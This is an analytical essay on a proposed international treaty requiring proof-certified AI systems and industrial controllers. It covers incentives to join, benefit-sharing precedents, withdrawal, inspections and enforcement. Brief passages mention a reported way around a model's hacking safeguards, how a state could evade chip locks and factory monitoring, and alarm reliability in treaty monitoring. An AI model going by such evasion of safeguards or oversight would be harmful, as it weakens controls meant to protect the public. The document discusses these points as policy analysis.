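The third row is the least expected. A company that has sold safety systems to refineries for decades already has engineers, records of past failures and customers who need certificates. Chinese suppliers such as Supcon would compete with it, mainly in China. A country that imports its controllers would have to give the foreign supplier enough detail about its plants to write the world model, which could also turn the supplier's expertise into influence.

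Unequal gains need not make the treaty unacceptable, since every party could still be better off than without it. Rivals, however, may mind how much the other side gains. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this in 1988 with a simple formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a state signs a treaty if U = V − k(W − V) is above zero, where V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much it minds the difference. If a treaty is worth 2 to B and 5 to A, then U for B is 2 − 3k, and B signs only if k is below two-thirds. If the treaty also prevents a disaster that would do 10 units of harm to each, the gains rise to 12 and 15, and B signs if k is below 4. A government that believes in the shared danger can therefore accept a much larger advantage for its rival. This may be why scientists who expect a catastrophe are more willing to propose such rules than officials who doubt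 it.

Each government also makes its own guesses at these numbers. Lee observes that China and the United States each want to prevent the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over them. Washington may focus on the loss of its best products, and Beijing on the American chips and American-trained inspectors. If each thinks that it would gain 2 and the other 5, both will refuse a treaty they would have signed if they had agreed on the figures.

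Narrowing the clause reduces both states' gains and the gap between them. A treaty that covered only listed chemical plants and power grids might be worth 1.5 to B and 2 to A. B would then sign if k were below 3, even without counting any disaster. Such a treaty would leave the leading chatbots, the armed forces and the race between the laboratories unchanged, which is probably why Washington and Beijing could accept it.

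## Access to technology in exchange for accepting the rules

A treaty limited to power grids and chemical plants might suit Washington and Beijing, but a country with no proof engineers and no AI companies would gain less from it and still have to pay to certify its plants. In arms-control treaties, richer members often give such countries technology, money or a say in how the rules develop in return for accepting the rules. Belfield asks how governments could reward participation in AI institutions modelled on the nuclear ones. That question is more pressing under a proof requirement, which many states could not meet without help.

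### The condition for joining

Suppose a government joins only if it expects to do better inside the treaty than outside it:

value of access + value of others' restraint > cost of compliance + value of staying out

Access here means whatever the members give a country in return for joining. The burdens of compliance include certifying plants, receiving inspectors and giving up any uncertified AI the country now uses. A country benefits from staying out because it can keep that AI, sell it, or rent data centres to companies that want to run it.

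Other countries' restraint gives a state a reason to sign only if that restraint depends on its signature. For a small state, almost none of it does. If the United States and China stop running unproven systems, Malawi is safer whether or not it has signed. The effect of signing could be large for a middle power with an AI industry, such as France or South Korea. If such a state stayed out, its companies could sell uncertified models around the world, and Washington and Beijing might then refuse to bind their own companies.

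The values in this table are invented and in arbitrary units:

| State and terms | Access | Others' restraint | Compliance | Staying out | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI industry, nothing offered | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | No, 0 against 15 |
| No AI industry, help with proofs | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes, 20 against 15 |
| AI industry, help with proofs | 10 | 60 | 90 | 50 | No, 70 against 140 |
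| AI industry, and members stop AI trade with outsiders | 10 | 60 | 90 | −25 | Yes, 70 against 65 |
| AI industry, clause covers only listed plants | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 | Yes, 25 against 20 |

The state with no AI industry joins if the members offer it something worth more than 15. The middle power has its own engineers, so the same help is worth less to it, and under the full clause it would want an offer worth more than 80.

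Members can instead make staying out less attractive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that combine rewards for joining, such as joint research and shared technology, with trade limits on states that lack certification. Without such limits, the last few holdouts would be the most expensive to win over. As more states joined, companies that wanted to run uncertified models would have fewer places to go, and the remaining states could charge them more.

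### Three earlier bargains

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It sets no amount or deadline. Much of the help comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation fund, which depends on voluntary contributions. In the early 2020s the fund's target was about €90 million a year for roughly 150 countries, an average of about €600,000 each, to support work such as cancer treatment and crop breeding.

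Recipients complain mostly about export controls. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to hold back the most sensitive equipment, such as plants for enriching uranium. Many developing countries have argued ever since that the group, which is not part of the treaty, is restricting what Article IV promised them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This made staying out of the treaty more attractive, because India had never signed it but could now buy reactors and fuel on much the same terms as countries that had.

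The text of Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, barring parties from keeping trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with the Convention. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, has coordinated controls on chemicals and equipment since 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from imported supplies. In 1992 its members promised to review those controls for states that complied with the Convention, but the group still exists, and Iran and others still cite Article XI in objecting to it. Developing countries have received training and laboratory help from the OPCW, including through a technology centre near The Hague that opened in 2023 and cost about €34 million.

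The Convention also penalises states that stay out. Since April 2000 its parties may not trade with non-members in Schedule 2 chemicals, many of which have some industrial use. Almost every state has joined. Nobody can say how many did so because of Article XI, but the trade ban gave countries whose factories needed those chemicals a more immediate reason to join.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the clearest terms. It gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but China and India did not join at first, partly because of the cost of substitutes. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". A refrigerator factory, for example, could claim the extra cost of switching to a safer coolant, but not the cost of a new roof. The fund started with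 $160 million for three years, and the parties agreed to add up to $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The parties set a new sum every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount until then, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the protocol, has reported estimates of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) listed the next sum for negotiation in November 2026. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the fund's committee approved $111 million at its July meeting for projects in 93 countries, an average of about $1.2 million per country. Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the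 ozone-depleting substances that the protocol bans.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund probably worked better than Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it committed a specific sum to a specific purpose. The protocol also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. Refrigerator makers had substitutes to switch to, and an industrial plant could similarly switch to a formally verified controller, but a fund cannot supply certified chatbots until someone can make them.

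### What the members could offer

Free proof checkers and proof languages would cost the least to provide, but they would be a weak incentive because anyone can already download them. A library of world models for common pumps, valves and transformers would be a stronger incentive, because many countries have few people who can write such models in a formal language.

The members could also pay for a shared laboratory that verifies systems on request. A ministry would send its controller and a description of the plant, and the laboratory would return a certificate that any member could check. If each proof took as much work as seL4's 27 person-years, it would cost about $4 million at an assumed $150,000 per person-year. Certifying 5,000 plants in developing countries would cost about $20 billion if every proof started from scratch.

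The cost would be much lower if the plants shared designs. If 100 controller designs covered all 5,000 plants, the laboratory could prove each design once, for about $400 million in total. Each proof would hold for any plant whose measurements fell within stated ranges. Describing and measuring the plants would add $375 million if each took half a person-year. The combined cost of about $780 million is less than the Multilateral Fund's last three-year budget. These assumptions are crude, but a fund of roughly that size looks feasible for industrial controllers, and AI could reduce the proof costs.

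Such a laboratory would be easier to staff than a joint project to build advanced AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a joint project that would be set up by treaty and share its benefits among the participating states. They would like it to recruit from everywhere but accept that security checks and the risk of misuse may limit whom it can hire. At a proof laboratory, an untrustworthy engineer could not get a false proof past a sound checker, though they could still write a misleading world model or leak the details of a plant.

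Members could give away certified controllers too, since software costs almost nothing to copy, but recipients would have trouble modifying them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that restrictive patent and licence terms have made it hard for countries to adapt green technology they received under the Kyoto Protocol. Certified controllers would be similarly hard to adapt, because any change gives a controller a new fingerprint that its certificate does not cover. A country that received controllers but no help with proofs would need the supplier's help with every repair.

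Many governments would probably rather have access to general-purpose models. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of one leading model cost about $18 at early 2025 prices. That was 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, although prices were falling quickly. Because these models have no proofs, the treaty would have to exempt the ones it offered from its verification requirement. Under the illustrative clause, members would also lose the free open-weight models they already use. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could impose new controls on a technology and then present easing them as a benefit. A government should therefore compare the offer with the access it has today.

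Computing power would have many uses besides AI safety, but it is worth little without electricity, network connections and skilled people. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. The members could instead reserve time in an existing data centre.

Seats on the body that approves specifications would cost almost nothing. Dennis and colleagues call this "sharing governance" and cite a UN count of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. Recipients have real power on the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, which has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and whose decisions need a majority of each group. An equal vote on specifications would still be worth little to a government with nobody who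 could read them, so the members would also have to train reviewers.

### Who is already offering access

The United States and China have reasons to share AI without requiring proof. Dennis and colleagues observe that leading states may use benefits to win markets and diplomatic support. In 2024 the United States and its partners pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, about a tenth of the Multilateral Fund's latest three-year budget. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building that July, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay.

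China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization for this purpose. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia among its first signatories in July 2026, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it China's answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the same event that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists making AI beneficial, safe and fair among the founding agreement's aims, but mentions no safety standard that members must meet and no sums of money.

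If the organisation provides useful technology on those terms, the countries that most need help will have more reason to stay out of a stricter treaty. A proof treaty would then have to offer them more than China already gives. But if China joined the treaty, the organisation could deliver the treaty's benefits, and countries would not have to choose between the two.

Some philosophers would object to attaching conditions at all. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. In one of its examples, the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. If people have such a claim, a treaty that withholds AI from countries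 that refuse to sign punishes citizens for their government's decision.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give several arguments for the claim, and the human rights argument is strongest where basic needs are unmet. A treaty could reflect this by giving flood forecasts and medical tools to everyone and reserving controllers, computing time and laboratory services for members. This would slightly weaken the poorest countries' incentive to join, since they would get some of the benefits anyway.

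### Whether access spreads dangerous capability

Peaceful technology has contributed to weapons before. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received more civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes afterwards. More reassuringly, Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract attention and give countries more to lose from sanctions.

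There is less time to react with AI, since a copied model can be in use the same day. Dennis and colleagues warn that nobody can recall a model after its weights have spread, and that new developers could pressure everyone to test less. They also cite work on AI races showing that sharing technology with a state that is behind can encourage it to race, because its chance of winning has improved.

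These arguments are strong against sharing model weights or unmonitored computing power, but weak against sharing most of what a proof requirement would need. A proof checker cannot be used to design a virus, and a certified pump controller is about as dangerous as any other pump controller. The main security risk in a shared laboratory is its store of plant descriptions, which would attract saboteurs.

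Members could share models and chips more safely by keeping them under supervision. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a joint body that could acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. Users could send requests to a model in a data centre without holding its weights. The data centre's operator could then refuse dangerous requests, but it could also deny access to a whole country.

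### When a government withdraws access

The US government restricted foreign access to two AI models in June 2026, although no treaty was involved. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn's Fortune report, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), confirms that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that evening, while its older models stayed available.

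Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards meant to block access to Fable 5's strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other companies' models, which the order did not cover, had the same weakness. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

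The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after cutting it off. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the company had promised to work with the government on standards for future models. MLex (2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, but Anthropic still had to coordinate with it on access for international partners.

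The risk that a supplier will withdraw access lowers the value of that access to a country deciding whether to join a treaty. In the earlier example, access was worth 20 to the state with no AI industry. Suppose the chance of withdrawal in any year is 10%, and that losing access would mean a loss of 40 because the state's hospitals and utilities had come to depend on it. The expected value of access is then 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40, or 14. This is less than the 15 the state gives up by joining, so it stays out. Dennis and colleagues add that a supplier could threaten withdrawal to get its way on unrelated policies.

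The damage depends on the kind of help:

| Offer | What the state keeps if the supplier stops |
|---|---|
| Proof tools and world-model library | Everything it has downloaded |
| Shared laboratory | Its existing certificates, until the specification changes |
| Certified controllers | The controllers, but no new repairs |
| Models run in the supplier's data centre | Nothing |
| Rented computing power | Nothing |
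| Seat on the specification committee | The seat, if the treaty text grants it |

The Multilateral Fund's grants mostly belong in the safer half of this table, because a factory that has switched coolants keeps its new equipment. The recipient could also break its side of the bargain, so the fund often pays in instalments and releases the next one after checking that consumption has fallen. A proof fund could similarly pay for the next group of plants after inspectors confirm that the first group is running its certified software.

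The treaty would still need a rule for models that suddenly turn out to be unsafe, as the American government believed Fable 5 had. The rule could require a supplier to withdraw such a model from everyone or from no one. A government with a real safety concern would lose little, because a method for getting round a safeguard works equally well for an American criminal and a French one. The American government might reply that it can prosecute the American criminal more easily.

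*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, identifies the difficulty of enforcing benefit-sharing promises over time as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. It proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an order would violate a particular treaty. An agent that managed access to a shared model could refuse an order to cut off a member. But the supplier's officials could switch off the agent, or the data centre it runs in. Keeping a second copy of the model in another member's territory would give better protection, but that site would also have to be guarded against theft.

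### AI that writes proofs

AI provers could remove the need for some of this help. A ministry that used one would not have to employ people trained in proof languages, and its own checker would still reject invalid proofs. This makes relying on a foreign company's prover unusually safe, whereas the ministry would have no comparable way to check medical advice from a foreign chatbot.

The ministry would still depend on the prover's owner for new proofs. Under the illustrative clause, certificates remain valid for six months after the parties change the specification. A 19-day suspension like the one in June would use about a tenth of that time. After a year-long suspension, any plant whose old proof did not meet the new specification would have no valid certificate, and its operator would have to shut the system down or break the treaty. The owner could delay proofs without openly refusing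 them, by serving its own country's companies first. It would also see the plant descriptions that customers submitted.

An open-weight prover avoids most of these problems, because the ministry can run it on its own machines and nobody can switch it off from abroad. DeepSeek's prover would work if the parties exempted its largest version from the clause. An open prover may still lag behind the best private ones, which matters most for large and difficult programs. The shared laboratory could keep a copy of a leading prover for those programs, with a promise of regular updates.

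A prover cannot replace the human judgement needed to decide whether a proof's premises are accurate. A country that let a rival's AI write both the proof and the world model of a dam would be relying on that AI for the world model, which no machine can check. If training money is limited, it would do more good spent on teaching hydrologists and plant engineers to read formal specifications than on teaching people to write proofs.

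## What follows a missing or failed proof

The parties need separate rules for four kinds of failure. One plant may lose its certificate because its ministry could not get a new proof in time, while another runs without one because its government never meant to comply. The same response to both would either punish honest operators or be too lenient on cheats.

### Four kinds of failure

The table gives one workable set of rules. Its five-day and 24-hour limits come from the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues.

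| Event | Who decides | How fast | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system has no certificate | Inspectors, or the treaty's council if the state disputes their finding | Hours to stop the program, five days to explain | A certified backup takes over, and concealment counts as a breach |
| A certificate fails the check | Any party's proof checker | Seconds | The program does not start, and the developer may try again |
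| A valid certificate rests on a false specification or world model | The Technical Body, using measurements | Days for temporary limits, months for a new proof | Every system that relies on the same premise runs under stricter limits |
| A state refuses to admit inspectors | The council | 24 hours | Penalties begin unless the council votes to stop them |

Missing certificates would be common, and most would have innocent causes. If operators patch the controllers at 5,000 plants four times a year, and each patch goes in before its proof is ready, the country has 20,000 lapses a year, or about 55 a day. The illustrative clause counts each lapse as a breach, so a serious violation could easily get lost among them. A better rule would excuse an operator who reports the lapse within a day and runs the certified backup until the proof arrives, but it would not excuse the owner of an undeclared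 system.

A failed check usually means that the developer made a mistake, so it need not lead to an accusation. A proof that exploits a fault in one of the checkers is more serious, because it suggests intent. Engineers might also find a fault in a checker that governments have used for years, which would cast doubt on every certificate it had accepted. Re-running 5,000 proofs at a minute each would take one computer about three and a half days, so the plants could probably keep operating in the meantime.

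Machine checking cannot detect a false premise in a proof, and regulators can miss one too. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX partly on a false assumption about how quickly pilots would react if a flight-control system misfired. Two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the FAA did. The aircraft stayed out of service in the United States through November 2020. Under a proof requirement, each government should likewise be able to suspend a certificate in its own territory without waiting for the body that approved it.

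Grounding an aircraft is safe, but shutting down every power grid that relies on the same faulty model might do more harm than the fault. The Technical Body could instead order temporary limits, such as a lower maximum pressure, while engineers correct the model. The operators would not have broken the treaty unless they had concealed what they knew.

When a state refuses to admit inspectors, nobody can tell which of the other failures, if any, it is concealing. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) makes the same point about nuclear material, that an inability to verify it is a deficiency of control and not evidence of diversion. The parties still have to penalise the refusal, because if the penalty were lighter than the one for being caught, every cheating state would refuse.

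### Hardware that refuses uncertified code

Tegmark and Omohundro prefer chips that do not run uncertified programs to courts that punish people for running them. Such a chip would block a program with a missing certificate or a failed check almost instantly, without a vote. But it would keep running a program whose certificate was valid but whose world model was wrong, until somebody removed the program from the approved list. It would also keep working after a state had expelled the inspectors, unless it needed a licence that expired.

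Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that if chips disable themselves when they sense tampering, an attacker could set off the sensors on purpose and shut down a power station's computers. They list tamper detection that provably catches every possible physical attack as a problem for future research.

A state that controls its own chip factories could avoid the lock without tampering with anything. Only A's government can enforce a law on a factory in A, and that government could order the factory to leave the lock out of some chips and record them as rejects. If the factory makes a million chips a year and reports that 70% work when 72% do, it gains 20,000 working chips a year that are recorded as scrap. That is four times as many chips as in the hidden cluster that could train a model like gpt-oss-120B in a month.

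To prevent this, B needs people in the factory. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would require monitoring of new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. It would count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and halt production wherever monitoring was not feasible. These rules might work if A followed them, but if A shut the inspectors out of its factory, B would have to fall back on the sanctions that locked chips were supposed to replace.

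A country that imports all its chips has no factory it could give such an order to. Locked chips would therefore constrain importers much more tightly than China or the United States, which would add to the complaint that a proof requirement creates two classes of state.

### Enforcement in the draft agreements

Under Articles X and XI of the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the matter remains unresolved, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would make it harder to carry out model weights on a disk. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for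 sanctions.

The Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and approves inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. In the website's version, a 15-member council decides by majority, so the accused country has at most one vote. The United States and China would probably prefer the consensus version, which would leave the inspectorate weakest in the two countries with most of the computing power. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having each of the two run its own independent verification, with access to everything the agency collects.

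As a last resort, Article XII authorises "Protective Actions" against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence. These include cyber-sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. The attacker must state its reasons publicly and stop when the threat ends, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation, but a government that had lost a data centre to an air strike would be unlikely to keep that promise. Such actions are also far too drastic for most violations of a proof requirement, such as an expired certificate at a pumping station.

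### One violator among 1,000 sites

A council has to judge whether an alarm is genuine before it uses any of these powers. Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 sites, one of which is running a forbidden program. The monitoring equipment has a 90% chance of raising an alarm at that site and a 2% chance of raising a false one at each of the others. The expected number of alarms is then:

- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 genuine alarms
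- 999 × 0.02 = about 20 false alarms

Only about 4% of alarms (0.9 of every 20.9) are genuine. The equipment is fairly accurate, but there are so many innocent sites that their false alarms, though rare at any one site, greatly outnumber the single real one. A council that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish about 22 innocent operators for each guilty one.

A further check on the sites that raised an alarm changes the picture. The table assumes that each check has the same 90% and 2% rates and makes its errors independently of the others:

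| Checks a site has failed | Chance that it is the violator | Chance that the violator has escaped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4% | 10% |
| Two | 67% | 19% |
| Three | 99% | 27% |

Each extra check gives the violator another opportunity to escape, but a more accurate second check adds little to that risk. Inspectors might open the servers or re-run the work, using a method that catches 99% of violations with only 0.1% false alarms. A site that fails both checks would then have a 98% chance of being the violator, and the violator's chance of escape would rise only from 10% to about 11%. Such a method might be too expensive for 1,000 sites, but inspectors would have to use it only at the 21 or so that fail the first check.

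Repeating the same measurement helps much less, because some false alarms have lasting causes, such as an unusual power supply. If half the false alarms recur every time, about ten innocent sites also fail the second check, and the chance that a site that fails both is guilty rises only to about 7%.

Information from other sources can matter as much as a second check. If an informant's report has already led the council to believe there is a 20% chance of a violation at a site, an alarm there has a 92% chance of being genuine, even though the equipment is the same.

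The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If all 1,000 sites were in one country, a single round of monitoring would produce more than 20 alarms. Most second checks would therefore have to be part of routine inspection, so that the parties could save challenge inspections for cases of obstruction by the host. While a check is under way, the host could preserve its records and switch to the certified backup, which would be a small burden for an innocent operator.

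### North Korea's refusal

In 1992, IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites that might explain the difference. In February 1993 the Agency asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, about seven weeks after the request, the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

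The Security Council responded in May with a resolution that called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. That agreement collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in Resolution 1718, more than thirteen years after the refusal. Scher and colleagues note that these consequences did not make North Korea stop.

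The inspectors acted quickly. The delay came from governments that did not want a war and could not agree on a lesser penalty. Bargaining achieved more than the Council's resolution, since the freeze held back plutonium production for about eight years. But the deal also showed that a state could refuse an inspection and be offered two reactors.

### Iran's referral and the return of sanctions

The IAEA's board took much longer to report Iran. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the Agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but lets it delay. The board put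 off the report three times before voting for it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, about 15 months after the finding. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new sanctions.

Yet the Security Council's older sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025, because a veto could not prevent their return. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council had suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal. Any state in the deal could complain that Iran was not keeping it, and the sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and Russia and China could not stop the process, though they refused to recognise the result. The drafters of an AI treaty could copy this method by writing the penalties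 in advance and requiring a vote to stop them.

The return of sanctions did not restore inspections. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that a year after inspectors returned to undamaged sites in November 2025, they had recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant. The Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that on 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war ended and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the request for access was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked.

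Iran is better evidence about military enforcement than about sanctions alone, since American and Israeli forces attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and it no longer knows how much survives. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, and Libnanews reports that they still do not know exactly where it is. A strike on an AI data centre could leave similar uncertainty, because it would destroy the chips and logs, but a copy of the forbidden model might survive on a disk elsewhere.

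### Syria's use of chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026) reports that Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country in 2014 and were all destroyed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«المنظمة الدولية لحظر الأسلحة الكيماوية» تعيد حقوق التصويت إلى سوريا* reports that the OPCW later documented further government attacks with sarin and chlorine. The inspectors had checked the declared stock properly, but Syria had not declared everything.

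Efforts to establish who was responsible were also disputed. In 2017 a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that April in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation's own staff identify the attackers in Syria, and in April 2021, four years after Khan Shaykhun, they suspended Syria's voting rights. AP (2026) reports that this was the first such penalty for any member. i24NEWS describes it as largely symbolic (*OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

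The fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 changed the country's conduct. The new government admitted inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. Nineteen of the 26 problems with Syria's original declaration remained open. Because Syria had never left the Convention, the new government already had a legal duty to declare these weapons, and inspectors did not have to wait for a new treaty. This gives modest support to penalties that keep a violator inside an agreement.

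An AI treaty could penalise a violator without Security Council action by letting the other parties stop recognising its certificates. Its companies could then no longer sell certified controllers abroad. This would hurt Germany or Japan a good deal, but the United States and China less, since both have large home markets.

### What a withdrawal clause is worth

A state can leave the agreement to avoid a penalty, so a penalty works only if it is smaller than the cost of leaving. If a breach brings state A a penalty of 50, in arbitrary units, but withdrawal costs it only 30 in lost trade and assistance, A would save 20 by leaving. The parties could make leaving less attractive by continuing to penalize a state for earlier breaches after it has left. The Security Council did something similar when it sanctioned North Korea in 2006, and the MIRI draft keeps Protective Actions available against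 former members.

The notice a state must give before leaving a treaty also affects whether others should join. A state may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' and the Outer Space Treaty on a year's. Suppose an AI treaty is worth 5 units a year to B while A remains a member. If A leaves, B needs nine months to restore the systems it gave up, and B loses 10 units for each month A is ahead. With three months' notice, A is ahead for six months and B loses 60. If A has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, B's expected loss is 6 a year, which is more than the treaty is worth to it. B should then refuse to sign, even if A has never cheated and never does. The treaty is worthwhile for B if the notice period is longer than four months, and with nine months or more B keeps the full benefit.

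This calculation assumes that A waits until its notice expires and that B starts work on the first day. But A could prepare before giving notice, because the illustrative clause lets states run uncertified systems at isolated research sites. A could then have a finished model ready to connect when its notice expired. The same exemption would let B keep its own model ready and shorten its nine months.

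The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad under the Council's control, or make them permanently inoperable. A state leaving because it thought its survival was at stake would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, which their draft does not adopt. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if a party withdrew. These measures would discourage withdrawal and so allow heavier penalties, but they would also make joining much less attractive. China has already objected to the possibility of kill switches in American chips.

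Withdrawal matters less if the treaty covers only listed industrial plants. A state that left would still have its certified controllers, which would be as safe as before. It would gain little by replacing them with uncertified ones, and its neighbours would usually have time to respond if it did. If the treaty also covered the leading general-purpose models, a departing state could gain an advantage within a day, so the notice period would be one of the treaty's most important terms.
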